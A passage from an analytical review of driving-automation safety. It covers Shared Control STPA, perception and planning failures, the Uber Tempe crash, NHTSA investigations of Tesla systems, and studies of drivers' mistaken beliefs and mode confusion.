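Monkhouse describes Shared Control STPA as a proof of concept. The main claim for the method is that it finds causes that would otherwise stay hidden, and the obvious test was to compare its Highway Assist analysis with the one by Becker and colleagues. Becker's team had not listed loss of stability as a hazard, a surprising omission for a system that steers. The Shared Control STPA analysis found drivers unable to override the automation, inputs that added together, and confusion about whether the feature was on.

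The comparison is weak evidence, however, because Becker's team deliberately excluded hazards that do not come from malfunctioning electronics and studied lane centring in general, whereas Monkhouse analysed a complete feature. The detailed diagram from Becker's team also covered how the steering, brakes and differential coordinate to turn the car, which the enhanced model cannot show directly. If that coordination fails, the enhanced model shows only the resulting wrong movement.

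Monkhouse did most of the case studies alone and acknowledges that 25 years in the industry may explain the findings as well as the method does. A small sign of this is that the thesis's main text lists 18 unsafe control actions for Highway Assist, while its appendix lists 17, omitting the one about braking too early or too late for an object.

In one case study, engineers at Oxbotica tried the model on Selenium, their Level 4 system, in a workshop. They liked the three layers, which matched the way they already thought about their software, and said that the approach kept the human "inside the control loop". But the workshop was too short for them to complete the full analysis. When they filled in the responsibility table separately, their answers differed. The table may be ambiguous, which would be a serious weakness because every later step depends on it. Or the engineers may have known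 different parts of the system, in which case the table was useful because it exposed a disagreement within the design team.

A fair test would give the same production feature to two teams, one using ordinary STPA and the other the new version, and compare the hazards they found and the hours they spent. Monkhouse proposes a comparison of this kind. Some differences would still come from the people rather than the method, so a conclusive test would need several pairs of teams.

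Engineers have meanwhile used parts of the work. When the thesis appeared in 2022, the Oxbotica team was still applying the method to the relationship between Selenium and a remote operator. A colleague of Monkhouse's at the engineering company HORIBA MIRA was using the model's blocks to organise a carmaker's hazard data. Monkhouse and Ward have since presented the model and method to the wider industry. Their examples include steer-by-wire, in which no shaft joins the steering wheel to the road wheels and software can blend the driver's input with its own.

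## Unexpected decisions by the automation

Several of the unsafe control actions in the Highway Assist analysis, such as braking sharply with a vehicle close behind, can occur without any contribution from the driver. Those that arise without a fault, which ISO 21448 covers, are often harder for the driver to handle because there is no malfunction to trigger a warning light.

### From sensing to actuation

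Conventional driving automation controls the car through a chain of steps. Sensors measure the surroundings. Perception software identifies objects in the measurements and classifies them, for example as cars or pedestrians, and prediction software estimates where each object will go. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and the steering, brakes and motor carry them out. This repeats many times a second. Each step usually treats the previous step's output as correct, so a small early mistake can cause a large movement of the car.

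Detection software gives each possible object a confidence score and passes on those that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false detections, such as a bridge's shadow mistaken for an obstacle, but makes the software more likely to miss real objects, such as a pale trailer against a pale sky. Developers can also require an object to persist for several camera frames. If a camera delivers 20 frames a second and one frame in a thousand contains a false object, the software detects 72 false objects an hour. Requiring three frames in a row would cut this to about one in 14,000 hours if the errors were independent. The actual reduction is smaller because a shadow that looks solid in one frame usually looks solid in the next. The rule also delays every true detection by a tenth of a second, during which a car at motorway speed travels 3 metres.

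A false object is obvious to the driver because the car brakes on an empty road. But when the system misses a real object, the driver feels no change and has to notice that the car has not slowed where it should have.

How the software classifies an object affects how it predicts the object will move. A person on a scooter has the height of a pedestrian and the speed of a cyclist, so the label may switch between the two as the view changes. If the predicted path changes with the label, the car may slow, speed up and slow again within a few seconds.

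Software can identify a pedestrian correctly and still mispredict what that person will do. A person standing at the kerb may be about to cross or may be waiting for a bus. Software that assumed everyone at a kerb would step out could hardly drive through a town, so developers have to accept that their software will sometimes fail to predict that someone will step out.

Many planners compare candidate paths by giving each a cost, for example

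J = w₁ × delay + w₂ × harshness + w₃ × closeness to others

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the developers' choices. The planner picks the path with the lowest J. Suppose that staying behind a lorry costs 10.0 and overtaking it costs 10.1. If the lorry slows slightly, the order reverses and the car pulls out. That is legal and may be perfectly safe, but it is odd to a driver who wants the next exit. The formula contains no term for what the driver expects.

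Even a correct decision can come too late. If measurement takes 0.1 seconds, confirmation 0.2, planning 0.1 and building up brake pressure 0.3, the car travels 21 metres at 30 metres per second before it slows properly. During that time the driver cannot tell whether the automation is reacting late or has missed the object.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, obtained the car's data, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traces each step of the failure.

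The car was a Volvo with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Uber's software did all the driving on a mapped route, but it was still under development. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and intervene, much as a driver must with a Level 2 feature. The road was dry and lit, and the software reported no sensor or system failure.

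Uber's software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other". It could assign a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects classified as "other" and treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict that someone would cross if it consistently tracked them as a pedestrian.

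Whenever the class changed, the software also stopped using the object's earlier positions. Estimating a velocity takes at least two positions:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / Δt

Each time the software relabeled the woman crossing the road, it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions, so it could not project her movement.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
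| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path | Car continues at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
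| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round it on the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; software suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | No new class | No new path | Operator turns the wheel at 63 km/h |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. When it first detected her, she was about 107 metres away, and by the formula v²/2d the car needed to brake at only 1.8 m/s² to stop before reaching her. The software did not brake because none of the paths it predicted for her crossed the car's path.

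The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 22 metres away and needed to brake at roughly 8.5 m/s² to stop in time. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber said the delay was meant to prevent false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. It gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and the operator time to take over.

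The operator could not know that this second had begun, because the software sounded no alert until it ended, a fifth of a second before impact. At that point, the software was designed to brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent the collision. It could not, so the design called for a gradual slowdown instead of the maximum permitted braking to reduce the force of the impact.

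By a rough calculation from these figures, braking within both limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to about 50 km/h. With the build-up limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted later, it would have been about 35 km/h. Either reduction might have made the pedestrian's injuries less severe, but the delay mattered more in the preceding 4.4 seconds, when gentle braking would still have been enough to prevent the collision.

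Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. In track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing body, the standard car also avoided a dummy or slowed greatly before hitting it.

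The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was visually distracted by her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators also criticised Uber for failing to manage foreseeable limits of its software. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, yet the software could not assign jaywalking pedestrians the goal of crossing the road. Uber expected its operators to handle jaywalkers instead, and included them in operator training.

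Uber later changed the software so that it kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, allowed for jaywalking, and braked without the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but that result came from a one-mile loop with a top speed of 40 km/h, and false alarms may have worse consequences at higher speeds.

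### Braking for no visible reason

Many owners of ordinary cars have experienced the opposite error. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars, after reports of sudden slowing with adaptive cruise control engaged. This included slowing when cruise control ran as part of Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more extensive driver assistance systems. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, counts reports from about 25,900 vehicles. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road.

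NHTSA observed that the pattern in Tesla's data partly matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. This fits the threshold problem, since radar can show that the road is empty when a camera detects an obstacle, but it does not prove that the lack of radar caused the braking.

The danger in this case is to the car behind, which is hazard H3 in Monkhouse's analysis. If the following driver copies the braking after a delay τ, and the car in front loses speed Δv, the gap shrinks by

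Δd = Δv × τ

If the car ahead slows by 24 km/h, or 6.7 m/s, a following driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond loses 10 metres of the gap. At 110 km/h, a two-second gap is 61 metres, which is more than enough. A tailgater half a second behind has only 15 metres and would be left with 5.

NHTSA identified no collisions. Drivers usually overrode the slowing with the accelerator, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop. Tesla changed the software in February and March 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Software updates may explain much of the fall, but complaint numbers are a poor measure of how often a fault occurs. NHTSA noted that earlier peaks had coincided with a recall and press coverage, and owners may stop reporting a fault once they get used to it. The agency closed the case because the demonstrated hazard was low,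 but stated that this was not a finding that no defect exists.

### A second and a half to correct a drift

An unwanted steering movement can leave less room for correction than unwanted braking. On a lane 3.6 metres wide, a centred car 1.8 metres wide has 0.9 metres on each side. Suppose the camera takes a seam of tar for the lane line, and lane centring follows it so that the car drifts sideways at 0.6 metres per second. The car reaches the edge after

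t = 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 s

At 30 metres per second, this drift corresponds to a heading error of just over one degree, which is easy to overlook. The driver has to notice the drift, understand that the automation is causing it, and steer, all within the 1.5 seconds.

The driver cannot use all of that time, because a car drifting at 0.6 m/s keeps drifting briefly after the driver turns the wheel. With a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², it drifts another 0.6²/(2 × 2) = 0.09 metres, so the correction must take effect within 1.35 seconds. If the driver notices only when the car is 0.3 metres off centre, an offset that is not unusual in normal driving, half a second has already passed, leaving 0.85 seconds to understand the movement and respond.

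A warning is unlikely to help, because the software must detect a problem to issue one, and here its measurements show the car following the lane correctly. The car would cross the line before reaching a car centred in the next lane, which would be 1.8 metres away when the drift began, or 3 seconds at this rate. The distance and time may be much shorter beside a barrier or an overtaking lorry.

A driver who knows that the car misreads this seam can save most of the time it would take to understand the error. Predictable automation is therefore safer to supervise than unpredictable automation with the same error rate, at least when the driver has only a second or two to respond.

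### Planners that learn from data

Making a car's decisions predictable is harder when a learned model replaces hand-written planning rules. In a rule-based planner, an engineer can find the line of code that made the car pull out, then change a weight or add a condition. A learned planner is a neural network, a large set of numerical parameters adjusted during training. Some learned planners receive a list of objects from separate perception software. An end-to-end model also handles perception, turning camera images into a path or steering and speed commands. Tesla switched FSD to an end-to-end model for city streets in 2024.

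Developers commonly train such models by imitation. The computer compares the network's output π(s) in situation s with what a human driver did, a, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the total error:

L = Σ (π(s) − a)²

This formula specifies behaviour only through examples, which may not show what the developers intended. Suppose half the recorded drivers passed a parked van one metre to the left of its lane's centre line and half one metre to the right. The average of these paths has the smallest squared error, but it leads straight into the van. Developers now avoid this mistake by letting the network propose several distinct paths, though less obvious versions remain. For example, if many recorded drivers roll slowly through stop signs, a network that imitates them accurately will do so too.

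Imitation data also contain few examples of recovery from mistakes, since human drivers rarely get into serious trouble. If the network drifts into a position that no recorded driver occupied, it has learned little about what to do there. Reinforcement learning gives the network practice in such positions by rewarding it for good results in simulation. The developers then have to express good driving as a reward, which presents the same difficulty as choosing the weights in J.

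The change makes some of the safety requirements from the previous section harder to verify. An engineer can implement "all commands must cease within a set time of driver input" as code outside the planner and test it. An end-to-end network contains no separate rule for "do not brake sharply for a shadow" that developers could inspect to confirm that the behaviour has gone, so they can only add training examples with shadows and measure the result. They can also surround the network with hand-written checks, such as a veto on entering a junction at a red light, but a late veto produces an abrupt manoeuvre, as the emergency rules in Tempe show.

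Explaining an individual decision is difficult too. Some newer models produce a written reason with each path. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes one such model, which was trained with reinforcement learning to make its stated reasoning consistent with its actions. The need for this training suggests that a stated reason may not be the actual cause of a manoeuvre.

Updates create a further problem for the supervising driver. Retraining can alter many parameters at once, so it may improve the system in one situation and worsen it in another. For example, an update might fix failures in 90 of the 100 places where the software is known to fail and introduce failures in 10 new places. The total would fall from 100 to 20, but half of the remaining failures would be in places where an experienced driver has learned to trust the car.

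Finding the new failures by driving takes a long time. If failures occur at random, showing with 95% confidence that they happen no more than once every D kilometres on average requires about 3D kilometres without a failure. For one failure in 100,000 kilometres, that is 300,000 kilometres, and strictly the count restarts with each update. Replaying recorded situations in simulation reduces the driving needed but covers only situations somebody has recorded or imagined.

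Rule-based cars often surprise drivers because they do not drive like people. They may wait for a gap that any human would have taken, or brake for a cyclist who is clearly staying in the next lane. Drivers base their expectations on human driving, so a planner that has learned human timing and distances should surprise them less in ordinary traffic.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner et al., 2025) showed that naturalistic driving does not require human examples. Its model learned in simulation by driving 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself. The model outperformed earlier ones on three benchmarks, including tests with recorded human traffic, and its behaviour was realistic when compared with human driving. This is good evidence that learned planners can fit in with other road users. However, the evidence comes from simulation, and the study did not test whether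 a person in the driver's seat could foresee the model's mistakes. If a model usually drives like a person, mistakes that a person would not make may even be harder to anticipate.

### Red lights and opposing lanes

In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating illegal driving decisions by FSD. Tesla classes FSD (Supervised) as Level 2, so the driver remains responsible for obeying the law. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars and lists 58 reports, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

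In six crashes that Tesla had reported under a federal order on crashes involving automation, the car entered a junction against a red light and collided with other vehicles. Four of the six crashes caused injuries. Several incidents occurred at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to correct the problem there. The repeated failures suggest that the software consistently mishandled something about that junction, rather than making random errors.

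At least some of the cars had first come to a complete stop. A driver whose car stops correctly for a red light has good reason to think it has recognised the signal. If the car then pulls away at 2 m/s² and the path of crossing traffic begins 6 metres ahead, it reaches that path in √(2 × 6 / 2), or about 2.4 seconds. The driver must notice the movement, check that the light is still red and brake with enough distance left to stop.

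Other reports describe cars crossing double yellow lines, turning onto the wrong side of a road, or going straight from a lane marked for turning. Some lane changes into oncoming traffic appeared to give the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. NHTSA therefore chose to examine whether unexpected inputs by FSD "forestall the driver's supervision".

In its general defence, Tesla has repeatedly said that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, as PBS's *U.S. opens Tesla probe after more crashes* reports. This correctly describes the driver's duty at Level 2, but a driver who fulfils that duty may still not have enough time to intervene. In a letter to Tesla of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA asked the company to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It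 also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the software's planned movements, any alerts and the driver's inputs.

By the date of the letter, the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports under the federal order and 4 media reports. These are allegations at various stages of checking, and some may describe the same incident. The figure of 2.88 million cars also cannot be used to calculate a failure rate, because it counts cars equipped with FSD, not the distance they drove with it engaged. NHTSA has asked Tesla for that distance. The original deadline was 19 January 2026, but Tesla obtained several partial extensions. NHTSA granted another on 20 March, when the case was still at the preliminary stage (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026).

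### Driving in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's other major inquiry into FSD, which has gone further, began in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. FSD relies on cameras, which work poorly in low sun, fog or airborne dust. Tesla added software to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. If this detection fails, FSD can miss a vehicle ahead without alerting the driver that the cameras' view is poor.

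On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall, and widened the inquiry from about 2.4 million cars to about 3.2 million (NHTSA, 2026). By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In additional crashes that emerged from Tesla's answers, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

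Tesla began work on an improved detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the agency suspects that the count is too low for part of the period.

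NHTSA followed up on 2 July 2026 with *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asked how long the software takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and the automation switching off. These three intervals determine how much time the driver has left to respond. The agency also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

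NHTSA also asked Tesla about changes that reduced false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, including whether they had affected the detection of real hazards. It asked Tesla to define "regressions", a term the company uses frequently in its internal documents on system performance, and to provide comparisons between software versions. These questions are not evidence that reducing unnecessary braking made the system more likely to miss objects, but Tesla's answers could show whether it did.

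Tesla asked for more time on eight of the 24 questions, including those on regressions, false braking and driver alerts. NHTSA moved the deadline for these to 23 September 2026 (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described the crashes from federal filings. The filings record that one of the systems was engaged, which does not establish that it caused the crash. Redactions also limit what outsiders can learn about the software's decisions or the time the drivers had.

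## When the driver expects something else

What a driver expects the automation to do partly determines how well the driver copes when it makes a late or mistaken decision. Human-factors researchers use the term "mental model" for the driver's beliefs about what the automation can do, is doing and will do next. The model can be as crude as knowing only that the car brakes for things in front of it, and still be right on most days.

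### Where expectations come from

SAE International (2018) distinguishes direct sources of expectation, such as test drives and ownership, from indirect sources, such as news reports and blogs, which reach people before they have tried the technology. Manuals and sales staff also shape expectations, sometimes inaccurately. Banks, Shaw and Large report in *Keeping the Driver in the Loop* that a Tesla service representative told Mica Endsley, who devised the three levels of situation awareness, that the company's automated systems were 100% reliable.

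Drivers probably learn more from how their car behaves than from anything they have read about it. In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman imagines a feature that stops at only half of all stop signs. Its drivers would soon learn to brake for themselves. If the feature instead stopped at 999 signs in a row and missed the thousandth, hardly anyone would be ready to brake.

Each time the system stops at a stop sign, the driver has more reason to expect it to stop at the next. Laplace's rule of succession, a rule of thumb, puts the chance of failure next time at 1/(n + 2) after n successes and no failures. That is one in 22 after 20 stop signs and one in 1,001 after 999, which a driver who passes ten signs a day will reach in just over three months. The estimate is reasonable, but it means that a driver who stays ready to brake will almost never need to.

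The display can correct a wrong impression of the automation's current state if the driver looks at it. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) describes an earlier road study by Wilson and colleagues in which drivers often learned that cruise control was off when the car did not slow as they expected, not from the dashboard.

### Four mistaken beliefs

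Drivers can be wrong about what the automation can do. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) analyses road trials near Gothenburg. One participant expected the Level 3 automation to work well in the city because of something they had read, although the researchers had explained beforehand that it worked only on certain faster roads.

Drivers can also be wrong about which mode is active. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* describes an experimenter asking the driver of a Tesla Model X to turn Autopilot back on. The driver had just come through a twisty stretch of road and thought it was already on.

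A driver who knows which mode is active may still misread why the automation is acting as it does. Suppose the car slows as it approaches a pedestrian on a crossing. The driver thinks it is slowing for the pedestrian, but the automation is only following a car ahead that is about to turn off. When that car leaves the lane, the automation speeds up again towards the crossing.

Finally, drivers can be mistaken about who is responsible. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic* describes a BMW study in Arizona in which Witt, Raisch and colleagues interviewed 18 drivers after a drive that required constant supervision. Eight thought the system was responsible for the driving. A driver who believes this may see no harm in reading a message on a quiet stretch of motorway. One of the Gothenburg participants made the opposite mistake and felt fully responsible at all times,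 even at Level 3, which is safe enough but removes most of the benefit of Level 3.

A better dashboard symbol can help drivers who are confused about which mode is active. It helps much less when drivers are wrong about what the car can do, because no symbol lists the objects the car will fail to avoid.

### An obstacle that the car did not avoid

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on mistaken beliefs about what automation can do. The researchers recruited 106 Volvo employees who did not work on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a modified Volvo XC90 that drove itself almost faultlessly around a Swedish test track, following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. The researchers told them all to supervise the car and said they could override it by steering or braking. After 30 minutes the lead car swerved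 around a stationary object in the lane, either an inflatable dummy car or a full rubbish bag.

| Experiment | Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Did the car brake for the object? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Brief general instructions | None | Yes | 6 steered away, only 1 of them before the car braked |
| 2 | 16 | Two-page manual on the car's limits and the driver's duties | To look at the road | No | 5 hit the bag |
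| 3 | 60 | 30-minute lesson, with a video about an obstacle the car does not detect | To look at the road; for half the drivers, also to hold the wheel | No | 16 hit the bag or dummy car |

Across the second and third experiments, 21 of 76 drivers crashed (28%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 39%). The type of object made little difference, since 8 of 30 drivers hit the dummy car and 13 of 46 hit the bag.

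Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used the videos of these 76 drivers to time their responses. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, as the car passed over a crest. The lead car then hid it until about three seconds before the point of collision, when about 58 metres remained. At 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), stopping in that distance takes moderate braking of v²/2d = 3.2 m/s². A driver who first waits one second for the car to react needs 4.9 m/s², and one who waits two seconds needs 9.7 m/s², roughly the limit of good tyres on dry tarmac.

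Steering needs less room than braking. At a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², the car moves two metres to the side in one second, so a driver could wait almost two seconds and still steer around the object. Most drivers avoided it without difficulty. Those who crashed were generally later at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and some never touched the wheel.

### Seeing the object and expecting to act

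Attention reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road. All five drivers who crashed in the second experiment looked ahead throughout the last five seconds. One had been about to steer but held back because they thought the car would go round the bag. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, 95% of drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act.

In a car without automation, seeing an obstacle more or less settles what the driver must do. A supervising driver also has to predict whether the automation will deal with it. The only evidence that it will not is the absence of braking or steering, which becomes convincing only as time runs out. Eleven of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late. Another driver had trusted the car partly because it had braked for the lead car throughout. Following a moving vehicle and recognising a stationary object are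 different tasks for the software, though it is natural to infer one ability from the other.

Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car's ability to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. They gave these ratings after the event, so some may have been explaining their inaction in hindsight. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that a few drivers may have looked towards the object without noticing it. Several of those who crashed could not remember seeing it before the lead car swerved.

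Where drivers looked and what they expected are also harder to separate than the paper's summary suggests when it describes drivers crashing with their eyes on the object. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not crash. A later analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had shown low visual attention during the preceding half hour. The drivers who trusted the car most may have watched the road less, in which case trust would also have contributed to the crashes through inattention.

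Nine of the 30 drivers who were reminded to hold the wheel crashed, compared with seven of the 30 in the same experiment who were not. Holding the wheel therefore does not guarantee a response. It could still help, because with groups this small the results are compatible with anything from about 16 percentage points fewer crashes to 29 points more.

Drivers also have much less reason to be careful on a test track. There was no other traffic, two test leaders sat in the car, and the obstacles were soft. Some participants said they had assumed a collision would not be dangerous, and two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment had chosen not to intervene. The 28% is therefore a poor estimate of how often owners would crash on public roads. The experiments are stronger evidence that some people who have read or heard about a limitation, and who are looking at the road, still wait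 for the car to act.

The BMW study found the opposite in real traffic. A safety driver in the passenger seat twice made the car drift towards the hard shoulder while it was steering hands-free at motorway speed, once with an urgent warning and once without. All 18 drivers steered back, responding 0.4 to 1.4 seconds after the drift began. Eight of them thought that the system was responsible, so drivers who answer wrongly in an interview can still act correctly on the road.

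One likely reason is that the driver can feel and see a car drifting, whereas a car that fails to brake feels the same as it did a moment earlier. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment by Victor and colleagues, 6 of the 16 drivers let a drifting car wander into the next lane, which was empty. The Arizona road had a wall or crash barrier beyond the shoulder, and Witt and colleagues triggered the drift only when the driver was already paying attention. The unannounced drift also always came second, after each driver had seen that the car could leave its lane.

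### Confusion about the active mode

The Gothenburg trials are the most detailed recent study of mode confusion on public roads. Sixteen people who already used adaptive cruise control drove a Volvo for about 45 minutes on a city highway. They could drive manually, use a real Level 2 system or, on some stretches, use simulated Level 3 automation, in which a hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car.

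Kim and colleagues found that five drivers took their hands off the wheel at Level 2, 11 times in total, although the system required them to hold it. Three drivers kept holding the wheel at Level 3, 12 times in total, although they didn't have to. Another three were unsure which mode they were in after their first takeover request. Two of them had expected the car to return to Level 2, which had been on before, but it had switched to manual driving, in which nobody is steering if the driver lets go of the wheel.

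Using the same recordings, Novakazi and colleagues identified 25 cases of mode confusion among eight of the 16 drivers. They attributed 24 of these to drivers not understanding what each system was for. Several participants thought both systems just helped with steering and speed, so it was not obvious to them why only one needed supervision. The researchers assigned a single main cause to each error, which may partly explain why they attributed nearly all the cases to the same one.

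Confusion is also difficult to observe directly. *Raising Awareness for Confusion* questions the common practice of treating behaviour that does not suit the current mode as proof that the driver has mistaken the mode. One driver who held the wheel at Level 3 reported trying to work out the difference between the systems, which is good evidence of confusion. Another might know which mode is on and hold the wheel from habit. A driver whose hands are in the right place may still not know what the car is doing.

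Having more modes seems to increase mode errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues in which drivers made more of these errors when they alternated between Levels 2 and 3 than with Level 2 alone. The people in Gothenburg were also new to the car, and all three cases of confusion after a takeover request occurred at the first request. Practice may reduce such errors, though owners with years of practice also misunderstand their cars.

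### What owners believe about their own cars

Some owners do not know which systems they have. Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do I have it?*, surveyed 1,487 people in the United States whose cars came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard, according to a catalogue of models and trims. Of these, 17.1% said their car had no adaptive cruise control and 29.4% said it had no lane keeping assistance, and many of those who were wrong were confident in their answer.

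A driver who does not know that the car has lane keeping assistance may be startled when the steering wheel moves. Relying on a system that the car lacks is more dangerous, but the survey could not detect this error because every car in the sample had both systems.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, questioned 1,260 owners who use the Level 2 features in their Tesla, General Motors (GM), Ford, and Nissan or Infiniti cars (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024, *Design intent gets lost in translation*). It showed them a video of a driver moving to one side of the lane and asked how their own system would respond. At the time, lane centring stayed on during this manoeuvre in the Ford and Nissan systems but switched off in the Tesla and GM systems. Most owners in all four groups thought theirs stayed on.

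Beliefs about hands-free driving were no more accurate.

| System | Designed for extended hands-free driving? | Owners who thought it allowed 30 seconds or more hands-free | Owners who said they never drove it hands-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | No | 45% | 19% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | No | 38% | 33% |
| GM Super Cruise | Yes, on certain roads | 34% | 25% |
| Ford BlueCruise | Yes, on certain roads | 47% | 22% |

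Owners' answers bore almost no relation to how their systems were designed. Owners of GM's hands-free system were the least likely to think that it allowed extended hands-free driving. The survey may understate the confusion among all owners, because the researchers excluded 1,491 people who could not find basic information on a picture of the dashboard. However, some of those people may never have used such a system.

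After watching a video of a trailer swerving in the next lane, owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48% less likely than owners of the other systems to say they would pass it with no hands on the wheel. This figure is adjusted for how often they normally drove hands-free. People may learn to keep steering when their system tolerates it, even if they cannot put what they learned into words. But the owners reported only what they would do, and because they chose their own cars, the difference could also come from the kind of person who buys each make.

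### Names and advertising

Critics have long blamed some of these beliefs on product names, above all Tesla's "Autopilot". The most direct evidence comes from an earlier IIHS survey, which Eric Teoh published in 2020. He asked about 2,000 American drivers to consider five Level 2 systems, identified by name but not by manufacturer. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. None of the five names described what the driver had to do.

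A system's name matters less once somebody owns the car. In the later survey of owners, Tesla drivers were only seven percentage points more likely than Nissan drivers to believe in extended hands-free use, and Ford and GM owners disagreed with each other even though both companies heavily advertised their hands-free features. First impressions probably matter most on early drives, in rental cars, and among buyers deciding what to pay for.

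Since 2023, California law has prohibited manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car drives itself. In December 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" was misleading, and threatened to suspend the company's sales licence there for 30 days. The department announced in February 2026 that Tesla had stopped using the term in its California marketing, so the suspension did not take effect.

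In its defence, Tesla has pointed to aviation, where an autopilot works under a pilot's supervision, and to its own warnings. The comparison with aviation is accurate, but pilots train for their role, and most car buyers know the word "autopilot" only from films and news reports. Banks and colleagues quote the warning that appeared when a driver switched on Autopilot, which said to keep hands on the wheel and be ready to take over at any time. In the first fatal Autopilot crash, in Florida in 2016, the car detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds in 37 minutes. This shows that somebody can see the message and drive as if it did not apply, although it does not show what the driver believed.

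The company also responded to the 2025 ruling by saying that no customer had reported a problem. This is weak evidence that customers understood the system, since people who misunderstand it do not know that they do. In the IIHS survey, 91% of Tesla owners liked their system's steering assistance, and most of them misdescribed how it worked.

### Training

Several studies reviewed by Kim and colleagues found fewer mode errors among trained drivers. Mode errors are easier to address through training than rare failures, because an instructor can demonstrate each mode and the buttons that change it. In the third Volvo experiment, drivers were told explicitly in a lesson between a day and two weeks beforehand that the car did not detect objects in the road, and 16 of 60 still crashed.

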